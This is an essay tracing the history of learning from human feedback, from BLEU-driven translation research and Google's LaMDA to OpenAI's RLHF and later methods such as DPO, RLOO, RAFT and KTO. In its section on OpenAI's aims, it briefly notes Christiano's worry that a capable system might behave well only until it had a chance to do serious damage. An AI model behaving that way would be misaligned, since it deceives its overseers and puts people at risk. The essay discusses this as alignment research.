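For English–German, reinforcement learning did not even raise the BLEU score on the test set. The human evaluation covered only 500 sentences, so it could have missed a small improvement. Google still acted on the result and left reinforcement learning out of its experiments on the translation service's own data, which was 100 to 1,000 times larger than the public data for a given language pair. In 2016 Google had the machines, the data and the raters, but it did not train on the raters' judgments.

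Six years later, Google had a general language model as well. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of dialogue models with up to 137 billion parameters. Google pretrained the largest on 1.56 trillion words of conversations and web pages, using 1,024 of its own AI chips for almost 58 days. Crowdworkers then held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA. For each reply, five other crowdworkers judged whether it was sensible, specific and interesting. Crowdworkers also judged the safety of replies in another 8,000 conversations, some of which were deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour.

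Google trained LaMDA to predict these judgments, so the same network could write replies and score them. When someone sends a message, LaMDA produces several candidate replies and discards those with a low predicted safety score. It ranks the rest by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

and shows the winner. Suppose a user writes "I love Eurovision", and LaMDA considers two replies:

| Reply | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Score |
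|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Me too" | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 3.0 |
| "Me too. I love Eurovision songs" | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 3.8 |

A system can use a reward model without reinforcement learning by writing several replies and showing the user the one that scores highest. If one reply in ten is excellent and the scoring is perfect, choosing from 16 candidates finds an excellent reply 81% of the time (1 − 0.9^16). But the system has to write 16 replies for every one it shows, and it cannot show a reply that it never produces. Reinforcement learning does the extra computation once, during training, and makes good replies more likely.

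Google used scorers trained on the ratings to select 800,000 good turns from 2.5 million turns of dialogue in LaMDA's pretraining data, then fine-tuned LaMDA to imitate them. It did not fine-tune LaMDA on the model's own successful replies.

Fine-tuning improved LaMDA's quality, safety and factual support at every model size, while increasing model size alone did little for safety. Evaluators judged 92.3% of the finished system's replies sensible, and Thoppilan and colleagues estimate that pretraining alone might need a model several orders of magnitude larger to match that. LaMDA also wrote more interesting replies than crowdworkers, although the paper calls this a weak standard because the workers had little training or incentive to write well.

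Google therefore had a large general model, a reward model and plenty of human judgments at about the time OpenAI finished InstructGPT, but it seems to have had a different goal. LaMDA's raters judged whether a reply made good conversation, and a reply can be sensible, specific and interesting without carrying out a request. Most of InstructGPT's customers wanted work done. About 46% of the customer prompts used for its reward model asked for a piece of text, and only 8% were chat. Thoppilan and colleagues did test how helpful LaMDA was in particular roles, such as teaching, but LaMDA's main training signals did not measure helpfulness.

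Filtering and ranking may also have worked well enough that Google saw little need for reinforcement learning. The company gave the public only limited access to LaMDA before ChatGPT appeared, so it had less chance to learn what people wanted from such a system.

### Do universities invent and companies scale up?

Natasha Jaques trained chatbots on human reactions at MIT before joining Google. In a Talk RL interview recorded shortly after ChatGPT's release, she said that academics test new ideas at a small scale and companies then build the ones that work into large systems. Her example was the KL penalty, which she had used on "a very, very small scale" and which OpenAI later adopted. She said that companies were encouraging researchers to join teams of 30 or 50 people whose work looked more like engineering, and that Google teams were writing their own version of OpenAI's method. She was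 about to leave Google for the University of Washington because she wanted more freedom to try ideas.

Jaques's account fits the KL penalty well, but the other main component, the reward model, came from industry. She points out that OpenAI's reward models go back to its own early work with human preferences, a small-scale test in simulated environments. The eBay study combined a company's data with a university's methods, so the boundary between universities and industry was never very clear.

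The division of labour also does not explain how a company decides which idea to scale up. Christiano writes that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to considered training on expensive human judgments impractical. Someone who believes this will not fund it, however much money they have. OpenAI funded the idea because a few people there already thought it was important for making AI safe.

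Even companies that committed money and staff could get disappointing results. Jaques described a DeepMind project in which a simulated robot followed spoken-style instructions, such as putting an orange duck on a bed. About 30 people worked on it for two years with a huge collection of human data, and she had heard that it cost millions of dollars. The robot succeeded about half the time, though controlling a body is a different problem from writing text.

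### When strong models became public

Meta released the language model LLaMA to researchers in February 2023, and copies soon spread online. Other companies followed with models that anyone could download. Groups that could not afford pretraining could now start from a pretrained model, so their work in the following years is a rough test of what they had lacked before.

OpenAssistant relied on volunteers instead of paid labellers. More than 13,500 people wrote 161,443 messages in 35 languages and gave 461,292 quality ratings, about 34 per person. Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues published the collection in April 2023 as *OpenAssistant Conversations*. Models trained on it did better on standard tests than the public models they started from. Many people were willing to help just after ChatGPT's release, but it is hard to recruit volunteers for every new project.

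Other groups avoided human labels altogether, helped by a simpler training method from Stanford. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as direct preference optimisation (DPO). It builds on a formula that Ziegler and colleagues had already used to calculate the best possible policy for a given reward and KL penalty:

p*(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) · e^( r(x, y) / β )

Here p₀ is the starting model, r the reward and β the weight of the penalty. An answer's probability rises exponentially with its reward. Turning the formula around gives the reward in terms of the policy:

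r(x, y) = β · log( p*(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ) + a term that depends only on x

In a comparison of two answers to the same prompt, the last term cancels. Putting the rest into the usual loss for a reward model gives

−log σ( β · log( p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x) ) − β · log( p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x) ) )

where y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. Training lowers this loss by making preferred answers more probable, relative to the starting model, than rejected ones. It needs no separate reward model, no value network and no new answers during training, so two networks do the work of four. The price is that the policy learns only from answers already in the data.

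In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used DPO to train its Zephyr model. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues began with Mistral 7B, a public model with 7 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on conversations written by an OpenAI model. They then applied DPO, using answers to about 64,000 prompts. GPT-4 had scored these answers in place of human labellers. Training took a few hours on 16 GPUs. Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Meta's Llama 2 chat model scored 6.86, although it was ten times the size and had been trained on more than a million human comparisons.

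The comparison favors Zephyr, because GPT-4 grades the answers on MT-Bench and also supplied the preferences Zephyr learned from. A small project like Zephyr could also build on a great deal of work that others had paid for. Mistral had funded the pretraining, and OpenAI had funded the human judgments that helped make GPT-4 a useful judge.

Tülu 3, which the non-profit Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released in 2024, was a larger effort. Lambert and colleagues started with Meta's Llama 3.1, fine-tuned it on about 940,000 examples, and trained the 8-billion-parameter version on roughly 270,000 preference pairs, for which an AI model was the main judge. They finished with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The resulting models did better on average than Meta's own instruction-following versions of Llama 3.1. A group outside the largest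 companies could match one of them at the later stages of training, but only by starting from that company's model.

Later projects needed even less. In early 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere described s1, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model made by fine-tuning a public Qwen model on only 1,000 questions with worked solutions. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. s1 beat o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model, on competition mathematics. The worked solutions came from a Google model, so s1 again depended on expensive systems that others had built.

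By 2026, academics routinely ran reinforcement learning experiments on language models. Several of the sharpening studies, for example, started from public models such as Qwen and Llama. In 2018, research groups rarely had access to general models of this quality, whatever their budget.

### Which resource was missing?

The later stages of training quickly became cheap. Public software replaced much of the infrastructure that OpenAI had to build, DPO cut the number of networks needed from four to two, and AI judges replaced many of the paid labellers. All three changes depend on having a strong general model to train or to use as the judge.

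Pretraining remained too expensive for most universities, although the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, trains its Olmo models from scratch and publishes the data and code. Collecting new human judgments also remained expensive, and AI judges can't replace them in situations where the AI is wrong about what people want.

Too few labels and too little memory limited the work at Heidelberg in 2018, but removing those limits would only have produced a better translation system. Anyone trying to build an assistant lacked a strong general model to start from. Once such models were public, small groups built good assistants using volunteers' labels or no new human labels, and computing power that a university could rent.

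Strong public models arrived just after ChatGPT, which weakens this evidence. The groups that used them knew what to build and that it would work, and they could copy answers from existing assistants. A university with LLaMA in 2018 would have had none of these advantages. Google's experience suggests that they mattered. By early 2022 it had a comparable model and far more money than any university, but it used its raters to make LaMDA better at conversation.

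## Research was organised around automatic scores and fixed tasks

When Google tried reinforcement learning on its translation system in 2016, it used an automatic score as the reward, even though it had bilingual raters. Most translation researchers would have done the same, because BLEU had been the field's standard measure for more than a decade and anyone who wanted to publish a better system had to show a higher BLEU score. According to this explanation, researchers missed the larger use of human feedback because they were trying to raise a score on a fixed task rather than serve people.

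### A measure that takes seconds

Translation projects used to rely on committees of raters, who judged how fluent a translation was and how much of the meaning it kept. Papineni and colleagues, from IBM and the research organisation MITRE, considered this too expensive for rapid development. In *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) also complained that committees changed and that nobody could tell whether a 4 on a five-point scale meant the same as a 6 on a seven-point one. The automatic score BLEU needs only a set of human translations, which researchers pay for once and can reuse, and each test takes seconds.

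BLEU measures what share of a translation's words also occur in the reference, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. If p₁ to p₄ are these shares, c is the translation's length and r is the reference's, then

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4), where B = 1 if c ≥ r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c < r

With "Heavy thunderstorm over the capital" as the reference, three translations score as follows:

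| Translation | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | B | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy thunderstorm over the village | 4/5 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 67 |
| Heavy thunderstorm over the | 4/4 | 3/3 | 2/2 | 1/1 | 0.78 | 78 |
| Violent storm above the capital | 2/5 | 1/4 | 0/3 | 0/2 | 1 | 0 |

The factor B penalises translations that are too short, although here the unfinished one still scores best. BLEU also counts a word no more times than it appears in the reference. The reference contains "the" only once, so "The the the the the" gets one match out of five.

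Such oddities matter less when BLEU is used for its original purpose, comparing whole systems. The formula adds up the matches over an entire test set before calculating the shares, so oddities in single sentences partly average out. In an early test, people judged five English translations of each of 50 Chinese sentences, three by machines and two by humans. BLEU's correlation with the judgments of native English speakers was 0.99. The test was easy because two of the five translators were human, but the result held up on French, Spanish and Arabic. Papineni and colleagues still called human judgments "the final indicator of system acceptance".

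Later researchers mostly relied on BLEU alone. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, examined 769 papers from the main conferences between 2010 and 2020. Of these, 98.8% reported BLEU, and 74.3% reported no other automatic score or human evaluation. In 2019 and 2020, the share with BLEU alone was 82.1%. Researchers proposed at least 108 supposedly better measures between 2010 and 2020, but 89% of these never appeared in another translation paper at those conferences. Reviewers also put pressure on researchers to report BLEU. In 2017, one was "rather suspicious" of a paper that gave results on a rival measure but not BLEU.

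Researchers also gave a lot of weight to small differences in BLEU scores. When Marie and colleagues split and tidied one Chinese–English system's output in several common ways, the BLEU score for the same translations varied between 36.6 and 39.5. In a Japanese–English contest, one system had the highest BLEU score by 1.1 points, but the human judges preferred another.

### From yardstick to reward

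Researchers first brought reinforcement learning into neural translation to fix two problems with ordinary training. A translation model learns to predict each word from the correct words before it, but in use it has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes. Researchers also trained the model to predict individual words but judged its translations by BLEU. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato and colleagues tackled both problems by letting the model write part or all of a sentence and rewarding the result. They used BLEU as the reward for translations and ROUGE, which measures how much of the reference the output reproduces, for headlines, because they would test the model with the same measures.

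An experiment by Ranzato and colleagues shows that gains can be specific to the score used in training. Ordinary training gave a BLEU score of 8.2. Training on BLEU raised this to 9.3, while training on ROUGE produced the best ROUGE score but lowered BLEU to 5.8. The researchers concluded that it is important to train on the measure used in the test. But if training on one word-overlap score can make another worse, a gain on either may mean little to someone reading the output.

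Heidelberg researchers Artem Sokolov, Stefan Riezler and Tanguy Urvoy wanted translation systems to adapt to a user who would only indicate how good each translation was. In their experiments for *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (2016), a program took the user's place. It compared each translation with a hidden reference and gave the system only the resulting score. This design was standard in research on bandit learning, and it has the advantages that anyone can repeat the experiment and nobody has to pay raters. Sokolov and colleagues developed the method further in 2016 for older statistical translation systems. In 2017, Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler applied it to neural systems and found large gains on unfamiliar text.

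In principle, this method needs no reference translations. But when Kreutzer and colleagues obtained real ratings from eBay, they couldn't use the method with them, because the ratings came from a stored log. They ran it only with ratings simulated by BLEU. In 2017, Nguyen and colleagues pointed out that all the work they knew of assumed the feedback was exactly the score to be maximised, an assumption they called "highly unrealistic". They added noise to their ratings, but those ratings also began as BLEU scores.

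### A contest without users

In 2017, Amazon and Heidelberg University organised a contest at the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) to interest more researchers in the problem. The contest's stated goal was to learn from "weak user feedback" instead of from skilled translators' work (WMT, 2017).

*A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2017) describes a task in which each team trained a German–English system on parliamentary debates, news and web pages, then connected it to an Amazon service. The service sent 1,297,974 sentences, mostly short phrases from product descriptions, one at a time. For each one, the system returned a single translation, received a score between 0 and 1, and could learn from the score before requesting the next sentence.

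The score was sentence-level BLEU, adjusted slightly so that a translation with no four-word match didn't automatically get zero. The references came from Amazon's editors, who had reworked translations to make them more useful to shoppers, so an accurate literal translation could score badly. The reference for "brenndauer: mindestens 40 stunden" was "40 hour minimum burn time". By this formula, "burn time: at least 40 hours" scores about 2 out of 100, though a shopper would have been happy with either. For about half the sentences, the organisers reversed English-to-German translations and used the original English as the reference. One of these references read "great for strengthen your nails and enhance shine", so a system could get a perfect score only by reproducing the bad grammar.

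Dividing each system's total by the number of sentences gives its average score out of 100:

| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Copying the German | 5.0 |
| Statistical system, no learning | 17.7 |
| The same, best version that learned from scores | 17.4 |
| Neural system, no learning | 17.1 |
| The same, learning from scores | 18.3 |
| The same, learning with a baseline subtracted | 16.4 |
| University of Maryland, retrained on similar text | 19.1 |
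| Neural system trained on the references | 60.1 |

*The UMD Neural Machine Translation Systems at WMT17 Bandit Learning Task* (2017) treats adapting to a new kind of text and learning from scores as separate challenges. The University of Maryland's leading system hardly used the feedback. The team found the sentences in the contest's permitted training data that were most similar to the German product descriptions, and trained the system on those again. The team also entered systems that used reinforcement learning. In the published totals, only one learning system beat its own starting point.

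Total scores are a little unfair to systems that learn, because these systems lose points when they try unusual translations, as they must in order to learn. The organisers therefore tested every system on the same 4,000 sentences twelve times during the contest. Some learning systems caught up with the static ones on the average of the single-sentence scores, which they had trained on. They stayed behind on the usual BLEU score, which is calculated over the whole set. That score sometimes fell while the single-sentence average rose.

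Sokolov and colleagues called the results promising. They clearly cared about users, so at least some translation researchers were asking how to serve people. But to run the experiment on more than a million sentences, they needed a reference for each one, and anyone who has the references can train on them directly. The system trained on them averaged 60.1. That figure is inflated because the system was translating sentences whose references it had already seen, but it still shows how much information a single score leaves out.

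### Small gains over strong systems

Most early studies tested rewards on fairly small recurrent networks. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, asked whether rewards would still help transformers that had trained on a great deal of text. Their rewards came from BLEU, and they mixed reinforcement learning with ordinary training. For Chinese–English, the BLEU scores were:

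| Training text | Without rewards | With rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 24 million sentence pairs | 24.29 | 25.04 |
| Plus 4 million Chinese sentences | 25.31 | 25.60 |
| Plus 7 million English sentences | 25.24 | 25.58 |
| Plus both | 26.13 | 26.73 |

Extra text without rewards added up to 1.84 BLEU points, while rewards added between 0.29 and 0.75. English–German and English–Chinese systems gained about half a point from rewards. Wu and colleagues presented this as a success because 26.73 was the best score yet on that test. Julia Kreutzer discussed the same numbers in a January 2020 blog post for StatNLP Heidelberg and concluded that the expected improvements "vanish" over well-tuned systems already trained on the same kind of text. The improvements did shrink, but rewards still added 0.6 points to the strongest system. However, a BLEU gain of that size does not necessarily mean better translations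 when the system was trained to raise BLEU. Google's raters saw no benefit from a similar gain, and its researchers wondered in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* whether reinforcement learning improved the translations "or simply the BLEU metric".

Another of Wu's results casts doubt on how much the rewards contributed. The extra Chinese sentences had no human translations, so Wu and colleagues used the system's own best attempts as references and rewarded it for producing similar translations. This raised the score from 24.29 to 25.22, a slightly larger gain than rewards based on human translations had produced. The additional Chinese text may account for part of the gain, but the result fits Choshen's later finding that a constant reward worked almost as well as BLEU.

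### Kreutzer's case for giving up references

Kreutzer's post goes beyond Wu's results by arguing that translation researchers were using reinforcement learning to patch the faults of ordinary training, on tasks where they already had correct translations. Other training methods might fix those faults just as well.

Reference translations also let researchers avoid the hard parts of learning from people. Kreutzer wrote that with simulated rewards "we can cheat our way around the real problem". With a reference, a program can score 50 translations of the same sentence, and it can calculate BLEU after every word to work out where a translation went wrong. A user will rate only one translation, and gives a single rating for the finished sentence.

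Kreutzer thought the real problems arose where no references exist. Sometimes correct answers are too expensive or difficult to write, although people can judge a system's attempts. In a conversation, the other person's reaction may be the only evidence of quality. A system may also need to suit one user. In all these cases, human judgments are inconsistent and in limited supply, so researchers have to collect them carefully and learn as much as they can from each one. Kreutzer wanted the field to ask how to learn from rewards "when we depend on them", rather than how to get high BLEU.

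This is a good description of the problem OpenAI was working on. A request for a story about a frog has no reference answer, so nobody can score the response by counting matching words. But Kreutzer's examples were separate tasks, such as small talk, database queries and translations for online shops. The post argued for a different source of rewards, not for a single system that would do all of these tasks.

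### Learning a reward from people

Translation also had a long tradition of human evaluation. Its annual contests collected human judgments, and one of them supplied the 7,200 rated translations that Nguyen and colleagues used to make their noise realistic. The Heidelberg and eBay projects trained systems on people's ratings, but researchers usually had people judge a finished system and didn't use the judgments to train it.

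*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) used 2,500 ratings of news summaries that another group had collected. Crowdworkers had rated five summaries of each of 500 articles, one written by a person and four by machines. The academics first checked whether automatic scores could pick out the good summaries. Of those that ROUGE identified as good, people had considered only about 40% good. BLEU's correlation with the ratings was about 0.3, far below the 0.99 that its inventors had found when comparing whole systems.

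Both figures can be right, because comparing systems is easier than scoring individual outputs. Averaging over many outputs removes most of the error in a score, whereas reinforcement learning uses each output's score separately. Böhm and colleagues therefore distinguish a good measure from a good reward. A measure has to rank outputs at every level of quality, preferably for many kinds of text, while a reward mainly has to separate the best outputs from the mediocre ones and can be specific to one task.

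The researchers trained a reward model on the ratings, using BERT, a pretrained language model, to represent the text. The version that learned from pairs of summaries, with the same Bradley–Terry formula that OpenAI used, had a correlation of 0.53 with people's ratings. The researchers then trained an existing summarisation system on this reward instead of on ROUGE. Its ROUGE score fell from 40.9 to 39.2, but three people who compared summaries of 20 articles rated the new version higher in 75% of cases and the old one higher in 15%. The test was small, but the preference was clear. The project used existing ratings and did not need a huge model.

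Something similar happened in translation. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) describes training on BLEURT, an automatic measure that was itself trained on human ratings. BLEU fell for three of the four language pairs, including a drop from 28.8 to 20.8 for Japanese–English, and a researcher relying only on BLEU would have abandoned the method. Yet human judges found that the new translations left out less of the meaning, though they saw no significant improvement in fluency and the results for accuracy were mixed.

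These two studies are the best evidence that the habit of evaluating with automatic scores held back feedback learning. It led researchers to train on a poor reward, and it could make training on a better reward look like a failure. But Böhm and colleagues abandoned the habit and built a better summarisation system. They suggested that future work do the same for translation, sentence simplification and dialogue.

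### What OpenAI was trying to do

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano describes his work on human feedback as a step in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. He was not trying to raise a translation score. Since 2015, he had thought the simplest plausible approach was to have people evaluate what a system does and train it to do what they rate highly. He expected this to have problems with very capable systems, because people might be unable to judge the consequences of the systems' actions, and a system might behave well only until it had a chance to do serious damage.

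Christiano was mainly interested in ways around these problems, such as having AI systems help people with their judgments. But researchers who thought human evaluations were too expensive to be practical, including many in alignment, had little interest in what would go wrong if the method worked. Christiano wanted to get the basic method running so that research on its deeper problems could begin.

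This aim affected the design of the experiments. For OpenAI's first project in 2017, Christiano considered using simulated feedback, as translation researchers were doing, to show that a system could learn from a practical number of judgments. His manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that using real people straight away would be more compelling. Simulation works well for comparing algorithms, but it would have been a weak answer to people who doubted that human judgments were practical.

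The aim also affected what the team did after each success. A summarisation researcher would have treated better summaries as the end result, but OpenAI treated them as a test of the method. Christiano and Geoffrey Irving both considered language models the most important place to study the method, and Irving wanted to go on to debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. When the second summarisation project produced a method that seemed ready for real products, some of the team began applying it to products. Ryan Lowe eventually led that work, which became InstructGPT.

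Christiano's account is also a defence of his work, so it may make the motives look simpler than they were. His memory of what researchers believed needs qualifying too, because translation researchers had been calling human feedback practical for years, though they meant free or cheap ratings from users. OpenAI was willing to pay for careful judgments because it wanted to find out what they could do.

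### Would someone else have done it?

Christiano also argues that the method "was definitely going to be done sooner or later". In his view, OpenAI worked on it before it had much commercial value, and others would have taken it up once it did. As language models improved, companies would have had more reason to make them do what users wanted. He adds that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have arrived at this method or something equally good.

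Oliver Habryka was not persuaded by the example of Schulman, who he thought was also motivated by safety. Teams at other organisations with no close connection to Christiano's work would be better evidence.

Small versions of such teams did exist. Researchers in Heidelberg were working on learning from users' scores by 2015, two years before OpenAI's first paper on human feedback. By 2019, researchers in Heidelberg and Darmstadt had trained reward models on human ratings and used them for reinforcement learning. Kreutzer's group knew of Christiano's work, so its own work wasn't completely independent, but it had come to the problem separately. It therefore seems very likely that the technique would have been discovered without OpenAI.

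It is less clear when someone would have applied the method to a general language model. Google had not used reinforcement learning on LaMDA by early 2022, although it had many human judgments. The commercial value of a helpful model might have prompted others to act, but ChatGPT itself did a lot to reveal that value. Christiano's claim is plausible for the method, but it doesn't imply that an assistant would have appeared in 2022.

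### The measure or the aim?

Even a very accurate score for translations would not have given anyone a reason to build a system that writes letters and answers questions. If translation researchers had given up BLEU in 2016 and trained on excellent human judgments instead, Google Translate might have improved sooner, and feedback learning would probably have had a better reputation in the field, but the judges would still have been comparing translations.

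The teams behind the Montreal chatbot and LaMDA relied on human judgments instead of an automatic score, but they aimed for good conversation and did not produce a general assistant. OpenAI's summarisation projects also had a single fixed task, but the people running them had a reason to move on to other tasks once the method worked.

The aim therefore explains more about why the assistant came from OpenAI, while the way researchers usually evaluated their systems helps explain why feedback seemed to do so little for translation. The aim alone was not enough, since OpenAI already had it in 2017, when its first attempt with language models failed. Christiano's plan also did not specifically call for a product to answer the public's questions. Much of InstructGPT's range came from OpenAI's customers, who typed in whatever they wanted done.

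## Which earlier ideas returned after 2022

After ChatGPT's release, many more researchers began studying how to train language models on human judgments, and some arrived at methods that translation and dialogue researchers had used years before. Reference lists help show whether a later team inherited an idea or came up with it independently, but they aren't conclusive, because people can cite a paper they took nothing from and forget one that influenced them.

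### A whole reply as one action

PPO, the algorithm in OpenAI's recipe, treats each token (a word or part of a word) in a reply as a separate action, and a value network predicts the final reward from the unfinished reply. In 2017, Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler had treated a whole translation as a single action with a single reward.

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) asked whether language models needed anything more than that. The paper clearly inherited the idea of treating a reply as one action. Julia Kreutzer, by then at Cohere's research lab, co-wrote it, and it cites both her 2017 paper and Nguyen's for the idea. However, Nguyen's system used a second network for its baseline, the kind of component Ahmadian and colleagues wanted to remove.

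Ahmadian and colleagues argued that PPO's value network has little to learn, because the reward model scores only finished replies. PPO also limits the size of each update, which protects agents that start with random behaviour, since a single large update can ruin them. A fine-tuned language model has less need of this protection because it already gives most of its probability to a few sensible tokens. In their experiments, the limit took effect less than 5% of the time, and removing it did no harm. Ranzato and others had found REINFORCE too noisy for text, which Ahmadian and colleagues attributed to random or weak starting models.

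Their best method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), has the model write several replies to the same prompt and uses the other replies' rewards as each reply's baseline. With k replies, the update for reply i is proportional to

Rᵢ − (sum of the other rewards) / (k − 1)

Suppose the reward model gives four replies scores of 4, 2, 1 and 1:

| Reply | Reward | Average of the other three | Difference |
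|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1.33 | +2.67 |
| B | 2 | 2.00 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 2.33 | −1.33 |
| D | 1 | 2.33 | −1.33 |

Training makes A more likely and C and D less likely, and does not push B either way. Leaving a reply's own reward out of its baseline keeps the average update pointing in the right direction. Wouter Kool and colleagues published this baseline in 2019 in "Buy 4 REINFORCE samples, get a baseline for free!". In 2016, Google's translation team had estimated its baseline from 15 translations of each sentence.

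Ahmadian and colleagues compared the methods on OpenAI's collection of Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's collection of conversations, using public models with about 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged how often each model's output beat the summary or reply in the collection:

| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Conversations (Pythia) | Conversations (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four replies | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
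| REINFORCE, one reply | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

REINFORCE with one reply per prompt, the version closest to the translation work, beat PPO in every comparison but lost to DPO on conversations. PPO's score of 32% may partly reflect a poor training run, since its replies averaged 17 tokens while RLOO's averaged 61. No people judged the results.

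*ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also went back to REINFORCE and dropped the value network for much the same reasons, so the idea might well have returned without Kreutzer. The idea has also had successors. *REINFORCE++* (2025) cites *Back to Basics* and has no value network, and *Back-to-Basics Revisited* extends the comparison to sixteen algorithms. Lambert lists a 2025 method called Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE.

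The algorithm returned after 2022, but it was applied to a different problem. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) needs several rewards for the same prompt. A reward model can supply them at once, but a reader of Facebook posts would rate at most one translation of a post.

### Imitating well-rated replies

At eBay, training a model to imitate logged translations with five stars had worked far better than using the stars as rewards, although imitating a random selection worked almost as well. A similar method became popular with language models. Dong and colleagues introduced a version called RAFT in 2023. A model generates several replies to each prompt, then trains on the one a reward model scores highest, as if a person had written it. Such methods are often called rejection sampling because they discard the other replies.

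RAFT can select better training examples than eBay could. It compares replies to the same prompt and keeps the best, so it can learn from difficult prompts as well as easy ones. eBay's log held only one translation per title, so keeping the five-star translations partly meant keeping the titles that were easy to translate.

Ahmadian and colleagues, including Kreutzer, point out that translation researchers had called training on the best examples "bandit-to-supervised conversion". They cite Lawrence and Riezler's 2018 study of map questions and one of Kreutzer's from the same year. But they drew this connection after Dong's team had done its work, so it doesn't show where that team got the idea. The method is also simple enough that many people could have thought of it independently.

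RAFT wastes information. Of the four replies in the table above, it would learn only from A, while RLOO would also learn to avoid C and D. With two replies per prompt, RLOO's win rate averaged 61.3% over the three tests and RAFT's averaged 56.1%. With four replies, RLOO averaged 61.9% and RAFT 59.5%. Unreliable rewards also harm RAFT more, because one error can rank the wrong reply first. Citing Nguyen's and Kreutzer's work on noisy ratings, Ahmadian and colleagues added random errors to the rewards. When the errors were large, RAFT's performance fell much more than RLOO's.

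Imitating logged conversations can now make a model worse. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small public model, to imitate ChatGPT's replies in logged conversations. Its score on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers, fell from 37.9 to 18.9. Unlike eBay's starting model, which had not been trained on product titles, Qwen3-4B was already good at its task. Some of the replies came from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, and users had shown dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

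### Good or bad

A user who presses thumbs up or thumbs down labels a single reply. DPO and OpenAI's kind of reward model cannot use that label directly, because both learn from pairs of replies. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that learns from single labels. The name is short for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses from a reference point.

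As in DPO, the method measures how far training has changed a reply's probability, r = log( p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ). The reference point z is the average of this quantity over the policy's own replies, which is the KL divergence from the starting model. Training then tries to increase

σ( β · (r − z) ) for a good reply, and σ( β · (z − r) ) for a bad one

In KTO, a good reply has to gain more than z, the average gain of the model's replies, much as a reward in REINFORCE has to exceed the baseline. Calculating z exactly would be slow, so KTO estimates it by pairing prompts with replies to other prompts.

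The function σ is steepest in the middle, where its slope is 0.25, so KTO learns most from replies near the reference point. Suppose users liked a reply of 100 tokens, but the model now assigns each token a probability about a third lower than before. Then r is about −40, and with β at 0.1 and z near zero, the slope is only 0.018. KTO learns very little from this reply, on the theory that a label so hard to learn is often a mistake, while DPO's loss would have its strongest effect in such a case. KTO may therefore also learn little from examples that are difficult but correct. When Ethayarajh and colleagues gave KTO a loss shaped like DPO's, its score on school mathematics problems fell from 53.5% to 42.5%.

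The psychology may matter less to KTO than its name suggests. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, the typical person weighed losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, but KTO generally worked best when the good replies together had 1 to 1.5 times the weight of the bad ones.

With the preference data behind Zephyr, DPO raised the mathematics score from 39% to 40%, and KTO raised it to 53.5%. Part of KTO's advantage might have come from having more training examples, since n pairs contain 2n separate replies, as in the Heidelberg translation study. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore kept only one reply from each pair, and KTO still scored 50%. On OpenAssistant's data, KTO with one reply per prompt won 63% of comparisons and DPO won 60%. The difference was within the margin of error, but KTO had used 72% less data.

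These results support the Heidelberg team's doubts that comparisons are superior. They don't show that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the public would work as well, because the labels came from pairs of replies that someone had already compared, with the preferred reply counted as good and the other as bad. DPO should also do better when the comparisons are consistent.

Ethayarajh and colleagues cite the Heidelberg study, but only as an example of human feedback in translation. For learning from good-or-bad labels, they cite other precedents, including recommender systems and a 2019 method that trained models to avoid bad text. They seem to have rediscovered the idea even though they knew of the earlier work. Others have since adapted it, including in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025).

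The same experiments offer some support for the view that early models were too weak. The methods Ethayarajh and colleagues first compared, including DPO, barely improved on imitation in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Clear differences appeared only at 13 billion parameters and above.

### Learning from what users say next

Hancock's 2019 chatbot asked dissatisfied users what it should have said, and Jaques's chatbots learned from signs such as laughter. Later researchers could use WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort the users' messages. In 26.5% of them, the user tried again with a correction or more detail, while only 1.25% expressed praise. After the fifth turn, such retries made up 83% of users' messages.

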